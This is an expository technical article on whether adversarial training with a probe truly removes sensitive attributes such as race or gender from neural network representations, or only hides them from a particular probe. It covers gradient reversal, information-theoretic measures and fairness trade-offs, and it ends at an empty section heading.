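# Does adversarial training remove information from a learned representation, or only make it harder for a given probe to read?

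## Encoders, probes and adversarial objectives

The intermediate values a neural network computes, its hidden features, often carry facts about the input that have nothing to do with the network's answer. A network that sorts tweets by mood, for instance, may also encode something about who wrote them. In adversarial training, engineers try to keep such a fact out by training a small classifier, or probe, to predict it from the hidden features, while training the network to make the probe fail. The probe often does fail, but it is less clear whether the fact is gone from the features or only harder for that probe to read.

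In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network on about 166,000 tweets to predict whether a message was positive or negative, and trained it against a probe to keep the author's race out of the features. The race labels were estimates based on dialect and location. Each label applied to half of the tweets, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. After 50 passes through the data, the probe was right 49.0% of the time.

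The probe would get that score if the features of the two groups of tweets had become indistinguishable, so that no classifier could do better. It would also get that score if the features still differed, but in a way that this probe, with its current weights, does not pick up. Anyone with the features could then train a better probe to recover the attribute. Edwards and Storkey (2015) wrote in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, an early paper on the method, that minimising the probe's performance ensures that the features contain "little or no information" about the attribute, but the score alone does not support that conclusion.

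### The loss and its weight λ

The network has an encoder, which turns an input x into a vector of hidden features z (the representation), and a decoder, which uses z to predict the answer to the main task, here the mood of a tweet. The probe predicts the attribute s from the same z. In Elazar and Goldberg's network, the encoder processes a tweet word by word, and its final state is z. The decoder and the probe are small networks of the same shape. Other papers call the probe a discriminator, an adversary or a domain classifier.

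Any layer can serve as the encoder's output z, and the choice affects what a probe finds. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, studied a language model that summarises hospital notes. They brought prediction of the patient's recorded race from one vector, the hidden state at the prompt's last token, close to chance. Race remained substantially easier to recover from the average of the hidden states over all the prompt's tokens.

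Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2019), in *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes*, put the main ways of using a probe into one formula:

L = L_task + λ·L_probe

L_task is the decoder's error on the main task and L_probe is the probe's error on the attribute. Both are usually cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label.

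When λ = 0, the probe learns to predict the attribute but doesn't affect the encoder's training. A positive λ promotes the attribute, because the encoder lowers L by reducing the probe's error. This helps when the attribute is useful for the main task. A negative λ suppresses the attribute, because the encoder lowers L by raising the probe's error.

The sign of λ affects only the encoder's updates. Training always changes the probe's weights to lower L_probe and the decoder's weights to lower L_task, the only loss they affect. When λ is negative, the encoder is therefore trained to raise L_probe while the probe is trained to lower it. This is a minimax problem, a search for a point where neither the encoder nor the probe can improve its objective by changing only its own weights.

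λ sets how much performance on the main task the designer is willing to give up. Edwards and Storkey point out that a representation that is the same for every input would defeat any probe but would be useless. Elazar and Goldberg saw something close to this when they set the weight on suppression above 5. Training on the main task became unstable, and its accuracy did not rise above 50%.

### One step of gradient reversal

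Standard training software lowers a single loss for all weights at once, which does not fit two parts with opposite aims. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, solved this with a gradient reversal layer, which they placed between the representation and the probe. On the way forward it copies z unchanged. On the way back, when the software works out how each weight affects the error, the layer multiplies the probe's gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder. Ganin and Lempitsky write λ as a positive number and put the minus sign in front, so their λ = 1 is λ = −1 in the loss above. With a learning rate μ, one step changes the weights θ as follows:

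- encoder: θ_enc ← θ_enc − μ(∂L_task/∂θ_enc − λ·∂L_probe/∂θ_enc)
- decoder: θ_dec ← θ_dec − μ·∂L_task/∂θ_dec
- probe: θ_probe ← θ_probe − μ·∂L_probe/∂θ_probe

In a toy network with one encoder weight and one probe weight, let the input be x = 1 and the encoder weight be w = 0.5, so that z = wx = 0.5. The probe has weight u = 2 and gives the attribute a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−uz)) = 0.731. If the attribute is present, the derivative of the cross-entropy is −0.134 with respect to u and −0.538 with respect to z.

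At a learning rate of 0.1 the probe's weight rises from 2 to 2.013, a small improvement. Without the reversal layer w would rise too, to 0.554, and the probability would climb to 0.753. With the layer and λ = 1, the encoder receives +0.538 in place of −0.538. Its weight falls to 0.446, and the updated probe gives the correct label a probability of only 0.711. (The example leaves out the main task, which would add its own pull on w.)

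How the encoder changes depends on the probe's current weight u. If the probe gives no weight to a pattern in z, that pattern contributes nothing to the reversed gradient, however much it reveals about the attribute. The network can therefore reach the second state, in which the attribute survives but the probe fails.

Instead of using a reversal layer, Edwards and Storkey alternated between updating the probe on one batch of data and the rest of the network on the next. Gradient reversal makes this alternation unnecessary, and *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) presents it that way. With either method, the probe and the encoder have to stay roughly matched. Edwards and Storkey found that a very accurate probe gives the encoder only weak gradients, while a very poor one gives it uninformative gradients. For a related reason,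 Fuchs and colleagues trained their encoder to lower the probe's error on flipped labels, which is numerically more stable than raising its error on the true ones. Ganin and Lempitsky tried a similar swap and saw no significant improvement. They also raised λ gradually from 0 to 1 because the probe's gradient is mostly noise at the start, with λ reaching 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 by the halfway point.

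### Why people suppress attributes

One purpose of adversarial training is to make decisions fairer. Deleting the gender field from a job application does not stop a network from using gender, because other parts of the application correlate with it. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tested this on 24,000 synthetic CVs. Even when the biographies contained no names, pronouns or titles, a classifier predicted gender with 74.5% to 80.2% accuracy, depending on which of nine language models had encoded the text. Adding a gender probe behind a gradient reversal layer to the network that scores applicants improved fairness mainly on the biographies that still contained those explicit cues. Gradient reversal is also the typical way to suppress demographic information in speech technology, according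 to the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026).

Privacy is another reason to use adversarial training. In *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018) consider a phone that computes a representation of a text and sends only that to a server, which should be able to finish the task without learning the writer's age, sex or location. Liu and colleagues are concerned about vectors computed from hospital notes, which the hospital's software may store or share under looser access rules than the notes themselves. *FedAU2* (2025) applies the method to recommender systems, whose stored description of each user can reveal gender or age.

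To transfer a network to new domains, Ganin and Lempitsky tried to remove information about which data set an input came from. If the features do not differ between the labelled data and the new, unlabelled data, a decoder that works on one should work on the other. A network trained only on plain handwritten digits correctly classified 57.5% of digits pasted over colour photographs. Adversarial training raised this to 81.5%, and training with labels for the new images gave 98.9%. *Bi-level Heterogeneous Learning for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses Ganin and Lempitsky's gradient reversal layer to make features of time series independent of their source.

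Fuchs and colleagues wanted to remove a misleading visual cue that their network used as a shortcut to judge whether a tower of blocks would fall.

Not all of these purposes require removing the attribute. For transfer and for misleading cues, the decoder only has to stop relying on it, and accuracy on new data shows whether it has. Privacy requires much more, because an outsider chooses the probe and can train it for as long as they like. For fairness, the requirement depends on how the representation is used. If one known decoder makes the decision, its outputs can be checked directly. But Edwards and Storkey wanted features that other people could reuse with any classifier, which is nearly as strict a requirement as privacy.

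In the adversarial training discussed here, the adversary is a classifier inside the training loop, and the inputs are left unchanged. In the better-known method of the same name, engineers alter the inputs slightly to cause errors and train the network to answer correctly anyway, with the aim of making it robust. *You Are What You Write* (2022), a paper on privacy in text representations, makes the same distinction when it discusses earlier work.

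### How to score a probe, and which probe to score

A probe's accuracy, the share of examples it labels correctly, must be compared with the accuracy of guessing. Li and colleagues report a probe that predicted a reviewer's sex with 62.9% accuracy after suppression, which is little evidence of a leak because always answering with the more common sex would score 62.3%. In Liu and colleagues' test, with five equally frequent race labels, guessing gives 20%. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) describes the baseline more generally as a predictor that does not use the representation. When the attribute has two values, a score well below guessing is also a leak, since anyone can reverse the probe's answers.

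Some papers report AUC instead, which is the probability that the probe scores a random example with the attribute higher than a random example without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Cross-entropy is a finer measure than accuracy because it also depends on the probe's confidence. For two equally frequent labels, a probe that always gives each label a probability of 0.5 has a cross-entropy of log 2, or about 0.693.

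A probe's score also depends on when the probe was trained. An adversarial probe trains at the same time as the encoder, so its score at any moment reflects a probe and an encoder that are both still changing. Li and colleagues used such probes. When they trained against a probe that predicted which of five countries a reviewer came from, its score fell from 53.4% to 22.1%, compared with 20.0% for guessing. They interpreted this drop as a gain in privacy.

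A fixed probe keeps its weights while the encoder trains against it. This makes it easier to defeat than a probe that keeps training, because the encoder only has to move the features to where one particular set of weights produces wrong or uninformative predictions.

To retrain a probe, the experimenter freezes the encoder after adversarial training, runs labelled examples through it, and trains a new probe on the resulting features. The encoder can no longer adapt to the probe, so the probe has time to find whatever information its design allows. The result still depends on that design. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, recovered far more from suppressed features than an earlier study had. They attribute the gap to the earlier study's retrained probe, a logistic regression that was weaker than the probe the encoder had trained against. Liu and colleagues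 guard against this by retraining both a linear probe and a two-layer network.

Elazar and Goldberg trained a new probe on the network whose adversarial probe had scored 49.0%. The new probe had the same architecture and used the same tweets for training and testing, and it scored 56.0%. On a test set of about 10,000 tweets, the accuracy of random guessing varies around 50% by roughly half a percentage point, so the representation still contained some information about the attribute.

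## Information that is present and information a probe can read

We can use information theory to quantify how much information about race remained in Elazar and Goldberg's features and to define what it would mean for none to remain.

The entropy of an attribute S measures how uncertain someone is about it before seeing any features:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

The sum runs over the attribute's possible values. Two equally frequent labels have an entropy of 1 bit, five equally frequent labels have 2.32 bits, and an attribute that everyone shares has 0. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats.) The conditional entropy H(S|Z) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows the features Z. The difference is the mutual information:

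I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

The information present in the features is never negative and cannot exceed the label entropy H(S). It depends only on the true probabilities of features and labels, regardless of which probe reads the features.

Strictly, removal means I(Z;S) = 0, which holds exactly when the features have the same distribution for every value of the attribute. For the tweets, the two groups' feature vectors would need the same joint distribution, because groups that match on each coordinate separately can still differ in how the coordinates vary together.

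A probe's score gives a lower bound on I(Z;S). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) derives this bound by writing a probe's cross-entropy as H(S|Z) plus a penalty for the gap between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so I(Z;S) is at least H(S) minus the probe's cross-entropy. A better probe raises this bound, but a bad score does not limit how much information about S may be in Z. Accuracy also gives a lower bound, though a cruder one. Taken at face value, the retrained probe's 56% accuracy on the tweets implies at least 0.01 bits, and the true amount could be far higher.

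### What processing does to information

If someone computes T from Z alone, then T cannot contain more information about S than Z does: I(T;S) ≤ I(Z;S). This is the data-processing inequality. *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) gives a short proof, which starts from an identity:

I(Z;S) = I(T;S) + I(Z;S|T) − I(T;S|Z)

The last term is zero because T adds no information about S once Z is known. The middle term cannot be negative, so I(Z;S) is at least I(T;S). In a network, the features therefore cannot contain more information about race than the tweet does, and no decoder or probe can recover what the encoder has really discarded.

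If the change from Z to T is invertible, Z can also be computed from T, so the inequality holds in both directions and I(T;S) = I(Z;S). Rotating, rescaling or bending the feature space therefore leaves the mutual information unchanged, as long as no two different vectors end up at the same point, but any of these changes can ruin the score of a probe with fixed weights.

Wu (2026) gives a small example in *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources*, recoding two bits (x₁, x₂) as (x₁ xor x₂, x₂). The xor of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The recoding loses no information, since a second xor with x₂ gives x₁ back. But recovering x₁ now requires reading two stored bits instead of one.

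### Readable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a quantity that does depend on the reader. They start from a probe family V, such as all logistic regressions or all networks with one hidden layer. For a probe f in V, let f[z](s) be the probability that f gives to label s when it sees features z. Then:

- H_V(S|Z) is the lowest average of −log f[z](s) that probes in V can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, with the features.
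- H_V(S) is the lowest value they can reach without the features.
- I_V(Z→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|Z) is the readable information.

So H_V(S|Z) is the cross-entropy of the best probe in the family. Without features, the best probe assigns each label a probability equal to its overall frequency, so for the usual probes H_V(S) equals the ordinary entropy H(S).

Xu and colleagues require only that, for every prediction a probe in V can make, V also includes a probe that makes that prediction whatever the input. Logistic regression meets this condition because setting its weights to zero leaves only the constant term. The condition prevents readable information from being negative and ensures that it is zero when Z and S are independent.

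If V contains every possible function, readable information equals the mutual information I(Z;S). For the usual smaller families, it is at most I(Z;S), and enlarging the family cannot lower it. Processing the features can also raise readable information, though it cannot raise mutual information. Xu and colleagues see this as the purpose of representation learning. No function of an image's pixels can contain more information about its label than the pixels do, but a simple classifier can predict the label far better from good features than from pixels. Processing can also make information harder to read. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly non-linear encoding may have high mutual information and low readable information.

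### One bit that a logistic probe cannot read

Let S and K be independent fair bits, and let the encoder output Z = (K, S xor K). This gives four equally likely cases. The last two columns show the outputs of two probes described below.

| S | K | z₁ = K | z₂ = S xor K | Hidden-layer probe | Linear threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
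| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

S is always z₁ xor z₂, so the two coordinates together determine S. That makes H(S|Z) = 0 and I(Z;S) = 1 bit. Either coordinate alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of S, so a reader limited to one coordinate learns nothing about S. Wu proves more general results of this kind, showing that a computer memory can hold complete information about a target while every permitted way of reading it yields none.

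A logistic probe computes a score t = a·z₁ + b·z₂ + c and gives S = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Its loss is log(1 + e^t) when S = 0 and log(1 + e^(−t)) when S = 1. Writing g(t) for log(1 + e^t), the average loss over the four cases is:

¼ [g(c) + g(a + b + c) + g(−b − c) + g(−a − c)]

Because g is convex, the average of g over several numbers is at least g of their average (Jensen's inequality). The four numbers in the brackets add up to zero for any a, b and c, so the loss cannot fall below g(0) = log 2, which is 1 bit. The probe reaches that loss with all its weights at zero, so the readable information is zero. The features average (½, ½) in both groups. Linear erasure methods deliberately make the group averages equal.

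A probe with one hidden layer can read the whole bit using two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, z₁ + z₂) and h₂ = max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1). The combination h₁ − 2h₂ equals S in all four cases. With the score t = 20(h₁ − 2h₂ − ½), the loss is about 0.00005 nats, and increasing the multiplier brings it arbitrarily close to zero.

The logistic result depends on the loss as well as on the probe family. A linear classifier that predicts S = 1 whenever z₁ + z₂ > 0.5 is right in three of the four cases. As a logistic probe with the score t = z₁ + z₂ − 0.5, it has an average loss of 0.781 nats, worse than the 0.693 from guessing, because the error on (1, 1) raises the total loss by more than the three correct answers lower it. Its decisions still carry 0.31 bits about S, since a prediction of 0 is always right and a prediction of 1 is right two times in three. An attribute can therefore be unreadable to every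 logistic probe under cross-entropy even though a linear classifier predicts it correctly in three quarters of cases.

Xu and colleagues found that the information readable from trained networks also depends on the probe. They show that, under some assumptions, methods such as Edwards and Storkey's minimise the information that the adversarial probe's own family can read, with no guarantee for other families. To test this, they used three data sets of personal records, with gender, age or both as the sensitive attribute. They trained features against each of three probe families: a classifier that takes a distance-weighted vote of training examples, a two-layer network and a three-layer network. Then they attacked each set of features with all three. A family usually extracted the least from the features trained against it. In one case, a two-layer network reached an AUC of 0.857 on features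 trained against the weighted-vote classifier.

### Ciphers, faint signals and exact encoders

If the encoder in the example withheld K and output only S xor K, it would have removed S in the strict sense, because both values of S remain equally likely without the key. Hiding data this way takes one fresh random bit for every bit hidden, so practical ciphers stretch a short key instead.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the cryptographic definition of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches k random bits into a longer string. No polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish that string from truly random bits, except with an advantage that shrinks faster than 1/k^c for every constant c. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist.

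Suppose an encoder hid the labels of 10,000 tweets by XORing them with 10,000 bits that a cryptographic generator produced from a random 128-bit key. Anyone with the features and the key could read every label, so the features leave at most 128 bits of uncertainty about the labels. If the labels are independent and evenly split, the features therefore contain at least 9,872 of the labels' 10,000 bits. Yet a probe retrained on the first 5,000 tweets could not predict the remaining labels noticeably better than by guessing. The training labels would reveal the generator's first 5,000 bits, but no efficient algorithm could use those to predict the next one.

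Xu and colleagues make the same point with RSA, a common encryption scheme. A family of ordinary language classifiers can read almost no information about a text's topic while the text is encrypted, but can read it again after decryption. Gradient reversal is unlikely to produce a cipher, but if ciphers are possible, the failure of every feasible probe does not prove that I(Z;S) = 0.

A more ordinary problem is that a signal can be too faint for a given probe to read. Suppose the encoder outputs the single feature z = 0.001·S, with no noise. One bit is present, because the two values of z never coincide. A logistic probe whose weight cannot exceed 10 reads about 0.004 bits, while one with a weight of 10,000 reads 0.99 bits. If someone adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mutual information falls to about 0.00002 bits, and no weight can recover the loss, because adding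 noise, unlike shrinking a signal, is not invertible. Rounding also erases a signal that is faint enough, but Pimentel and colleagues leave finite-precision arithmetic out of their analysis.

Most encoders always give the same tweet the same vector. There are only countably many possible texts, and far more real-valued vectors, so Pimentel and colleagues assume that the language model BERT never gives two different sentences the same features. If so, the encoding is invertible, and the features contain exactly as much information about any attribute as the text does.

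Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a stronger version of this assumption for decoder-only transformers, the design of most current text generators. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final hidden states is a very smooth function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with zero volume, which a random draw has probability zero of landing in. The proof gives one setting of the weights for which the distance is not zero, which rules out the first case. Random starting weights therefore give all prompts different final hidden states with probability one. Gradient descent preserves this, because its steps cannot map a region of weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume.

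Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six language models and found none in about 5 billion comparisons between 100,000 prompts. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for a collision. They also recovered prompts from hidden states by trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduced the observed state. On GPT-2 Small, this recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. The method needs the hidden states at every position, and they leave an efficient method that uses only the last position's state to future work.

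They conclude that when a probe fails on such a model, "it is not because the information is missing". They proved their theorem for ordinary gradient descent and not for gradient reversal, but it probably carries over because the argument relies more on the smoothness of the updates than on what the loss rewards. If it does, adversarial training would not remove the information from such a model, however long it ran, and I(Z;S) = 0 would be impossible to reach for any attribute that the text reveals. The exceptions are deliberate changes, such as adding noise, rounding the features coarsely or giving two tokens identical embeddings.

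Not everyone finds this sense of "invertible" useful. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse in practice. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) accepts that each set of hidden states has a single correct input, but treats computing that input efficiently as the hard part.

Mutual information is also hard to estimate. If every tweet has its own vector, a lookup table of 10,000 vectors and their labels fits those tweets perfectly but can't predict the label of a new one. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester, 2018) proved that without assumptions about the data, no high-confidence lower bound from N samples can exceed the order of ln N. This is a serious limit when mutual information is large, but it matters little for an attribute with two values, whose mutual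 information is at most 1 bit. For such an attribute, an upper bound is harder to establish, because a signal that no tested probe finds may still be present.

Readable information is easier to estimate, because the family V is known. Xu and colleagues prove that with probability 1 − 2δ, an estimate from N examples is off by at most

4R + 2B·√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

R measures how easily the probe family fits random noise, and B limits the size of the probe's log-probabilities. The guarantee is loose for small leaks. With 10,000 examples and a probe that never gives a label less than 5% probability, the second term alone is 0.16 nats at 95% confidence, almost a quarter of the maximum entropy of a two-valued attribute.

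### The dispute over the word "information"

Researchers who probe language models for grammar disagree about which of these quantities a probe should measure. The usual advice was to keep probes simple, because a powerful probe might learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the features. Pimentel and colleagues argued against this advice because, if the goal is to estimate mutual information, the best-scoring probe gives the tightest bound, even if that probe has learned the task.

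They accept an awkward consequence of this position, which is that a perfect probe would measure a property of the language and reveal nothing about BERT. By the data-processing inequality, BERT's features contain the same information about grammar as the sentence itself.

Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements did not behave like mutual information, either. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's features determine the word, and the word determines its fastText vector, so BERT's features cannot contain less information than fastText's. But on part-of-speech tagging, the estimate for BERT was no higher than the one for fastText in six of eleven languages. They attributed this to training the probes on limited data. They called for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" but did not attempt one, though they mentioned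 that Xu and colleagues may already have provided it.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, draw the opposite lesson from the same inequality. An encrypted document and its plain version have equal mutual information with the document's topic. A code that gives every sentence its own arbitrary number has as much mutual information with any property as BERT's features do, but is far less useful. They conclude that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". They propose measuring readable information instead, and treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the features encode a property.

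Hewitt and colleagues leave the choice of the family V to the researcher and deliberately avoid saying which family is correct, although the result depends on this choice. They also acknowledge that their measure of readable information does not account for how many examples a probe needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) had already proposed a measure that does. It counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the features, so a pattern that is harder to learn takes more bits.

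Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) revised the earlier position in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. They consider a probe that starts with no knowledge of the task and learns from N labelled examples, and they measure how much the features help at each N. The measure is zero at N = 0. With very few examples it can be negative, because a probe given a large vector such as BERT's may fit chance patterns in the data and predict worse than it would without the vector. As N grows, the measure approaches mutual information if the probe's model family includes the true relationship between features and labels, and readable information if it does not. Both quantities are therefore limits of a learning curve, and the disagreement is mostly about how much data and computing power to allow the probe.

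Neither quantity shows whether a network relies on the attribute. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how neuroscience, philosophy and computer science talk about representations, distinguishes between carrying information, holding it in a usable format, and using it.

Researchers studying grammar can choose the probe family V to suit their hypothesis. When the aim is privacy, an attacker chooses the probe, so Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the strongest one available is sound even for those who reject their definition of information. If adversarial training hardly changes the information present in a deterministic encoder's output, an experiment can at best measure a change in the information a probe can read, for a stated probe family, loss and number of training examples.

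## What the adversarial objective guarantees at its optimum

The argument that adversarial training removes an attribute comes from *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which trained a generator of fake data against a discriminator that separates fake data from real. The paper derives the best possible discriminator for any fixed generator. Against that discriminator, the generator's loss reaches its minimum only if fake and real data have the same distribution. If we replace the data with features Z, and "fake" and "real" with two values of an attribute S, then at the minimum the features have the same distribution in both groups, so the mutual information I(Z;S) is zero.

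### The best-response argument

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019) work this out for representations in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*. For a given encoder, the probe's cross-entropy is H(S|Z) plus the penalty in Pimentel and colleagues' bound. The penalty is zero when the probe outputs the true probabilities p(s|z). A probe that can represent any function can output these probabilities, and doing so is its best response to the encoder, with a cross-entropy of exactly H(S|Z).

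When λ is negative, the encoder's loss L_task + λ·L_probe becomes

L_task − |λ|·H(S|Z) = L_task + |λ|·I(Z;S) − |λ|·H(S)

H(S) does not depend on the encoder, so minimising this loss means minimising L_task + |λ|·I(Z;S). Gradient reversal also gives the correct gradient when the probe is at its best response, because a small change in the probe's weights then leaves L_probe unchanged to first order, and the encoder can be updated for one small step as if the probe were constant.

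If the probe comes from a restricted family V, the same substitution gives L_task + |λ|·I_V(Z→S), plus a constant. The objective then penalizes only the information about S that probes in V can extract from Z, as Xu and colleagues found.

Adversarial training can leave the attribute fully intact even at a global optimum. Suppose the task label is S itself, the decoder has a hidden layer, and the adversarial probe is logistic. If the input also contains an unrelated random bit K, the encoder can output (K, S xor K), the code from the previous section. The decoder can then recover S almost perfectly, while the logistic probe does no better than chance. Neither term of the loss can go lower, so this encoder is optimal for every negative λ even though it keeps all of S. A designer can rule out this solution by making the probe at least as powerful as the decoder.

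### Fixed, adversarial and retrained probes

The derivation assumes a probe that has fully adapted to the current encoder. To meet this assumption exactly, the designer would have to retrain the probe to convergence after every encoder update. Training the encoder against a fixed probe optimizes a very different objective.

Suppose S is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the encoder outputs z = 1 when S = 1 and z = −1 when S = 0. A logistic probe with weight 2 assigns S = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−2z)). For various changes to the encoder, the table shows the cross-entropy, in nats, of this fixed probe and of a logistic probe retrained on the new features.

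| Change to the encoder | Present information | Fixed probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 bit | 0.127 | close to 0 |
| Multiply z by −1 | 1 bit | 2.127 | close to 0 |
| Add 10 to z | 1 bit | 9.000 | close to 0 |
| Output z = 0 for everyone | 0 bits | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Maximising the fixed probe's loss favours the shift over real removal. After the shift, the probe always predicts S = 1 and is right exactly 50% of the time, which looks like successful removal if accuracy is the only measure. A larger shift raises the loss further, without limit. With a retrained probe, only the change in the last row raises the loss.

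*Optimal Obfuscation Mechanisms via Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same objection to cross-entropy. A mechanism can maximise an adversary's cross-entropy by swapping which outputs go with which labels, without changing the mutual information. The paper therefore uses mutual information as the training loss.

An adversarial probe adjusts its weights after a shift, but each encoder step uses the gradient from the probe's current weights. The objective is close to the one with a retrained probe only if the probe adapts much faster than the encoder. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) notes that the original convergence result for generators has a corresponding condition, an optimal discriminator at every step. In *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, Roy and Boddeti (2019) use a model with only three weights to show that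 the two networks may never converge without this condition.

Roy and Boddeti propose training the encoder to raise the entropy of the probe's prediction instead of the cross-entropy, so the encoder is no longer rewarded for making the probe confidently wrong. In the table, multiplying z by −1 would leave the entropy unchanged, adding 10 would reduce it to almost zero, and setting z to 0 would maximise it. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) also maximises the entropy of its adversarial predictors, and splits the representation into a part for the task and a residual part.

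The entropy loss helps when the probe lags behind the encoder, but it gives no stronger guarantee when the probe is optimal. The optimal probe outputs p(s|z), and the average entropy of those probabilities is H(S|Z), the same quantity as before. The encoder can also still maximize a fixed probe's entropy without removing S. If the probe gives no weight to some coordinate of z, the encoder can store S there and set the other coordinates to values where the probe's output is uniform.

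Roy and Boddeti prove that if the task and the attribute are independent, the optimal encoder makes the probe give every attribute label the same probability. This also requires the labels to be equally frequent, because the optimal probe's predictions average to the true label frequencies.

### Finite data and real encoders

The derivation uses true probabilities, which is equivalent to having unlimited data. With a finite training set, an unrestricted probe can memorise the label of every vector. Its training loss is then zero unless the encoder maps examples with different labels to the same point. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) describes the equivalent problem for generators, where a discriminator trained to optimality can have vanishing gradients, which stops the generator from improving. The paper attributes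 this to using a finite sample in place of the true distributions.

Designers therefore limit the probe's size or stop its training early. This makes training possible, but it replaces the penalty on I(Z;S) with a penalty on the information that the limited probe can read. The two premises, an unrestricted probe and a workable training set, are hard to satisfy together.

The argument also needs the encoder to reach a global optimum, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge they cannot guarantee for deep networks because the loss is not convex. In the invertible transformers that Nikolaou and colleagues studied, I(Z;S) is the same for almost all settings of the weights. The penalty |λ|·I(Z;S) is therefore constant across those settings, so a perfect, unrestricted probe would give the encoder no useful gradient.

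### What independence costs the main task

Even with perfect optimisation, it may be impossible to remove an attribute completely and still predict the task label accurately. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, S = 0 and S = 1, and the task label Y equals the attribute S for 90% of each group. Then Y = 1 for 90% of people with S = 1 and 10% of people with S = 0. If the features are independent of S, any decoder that uses only those features must predict Y = 1 at the same rate q in both groups.

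In each group, the decoder's error is at least the gap between the rate at which it predicts Y = 1 and the true rate. The two errors therefore add up to at least

|q − 0.9| + |q − 0.1| ≥ 0.8

The average error is at least 40%, whereas a decoder that used S as its answer would be wrong only 10% of the time. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, in general, if predictions are independent of the group, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their true rates.

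An encoder can attain the 40% by outputting "Y is 1" for 10% of each group, all of whom have Y = 1, "Y is 0" for another 10% of each group, all of whom have Y = 0, and "unknown" for the remaining 80%. Each output is equally common in both groups, so the output is independent of S. The decoder is always right on the 20% of people whose Y the encoder outputs and has to guess on the rest.

Zhao and Gordon also cover features that are only partly independent of the group. The bound then falls by the total variation distance between the two groups' features, which is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any set of feature vectors. For two equal groups, this distance is 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy of the best possible probe. In the 90% example, the average error is then at least 0.9 − a. If the best probe reaches 56%, the decoder is wrong at least 34% of the time.

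The bound can also be used to detect a leak without a probe. If the decoder's average error in this example is 15%, its rates of predicting Y = 1 must differ by at least 0.5 between the groups, so its output, used as a guess for S, will be right at least 75% of the time.

When the task and the attribute are independent, the bound is zero, and predicting the task need not conflict with hiding the attribute. *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (2016) gives a condition for meeting both goals when the adversary reads the classifier's output. If the minimax problem has a solution with value H(Y|X) − H(S), the classifier is optimal and its output is independent of the attribute. The paper notes that such a solution may not exist, because the attribute may directly affect the best decision boundary.

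Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on US census records, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and the attribute was gender. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned more than that. If a classifier predicts high income at the same rate for both groups, its error rates for men and women must therefore add up to at least 19.7%.

| Weight on suppression | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Gap in prediction rates |
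|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

The results follow the predicted direction, but the bound does not explain their size. The errors added up to 0.275 before any suppression, well above 0.197. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 made the predictions much worse and barely narrowed the gap, which suggests that optimisation caused much of the damage. The gap also describes only the decoder's answers, so the features may still leak information even when the gap is small.

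### How large λ has to be

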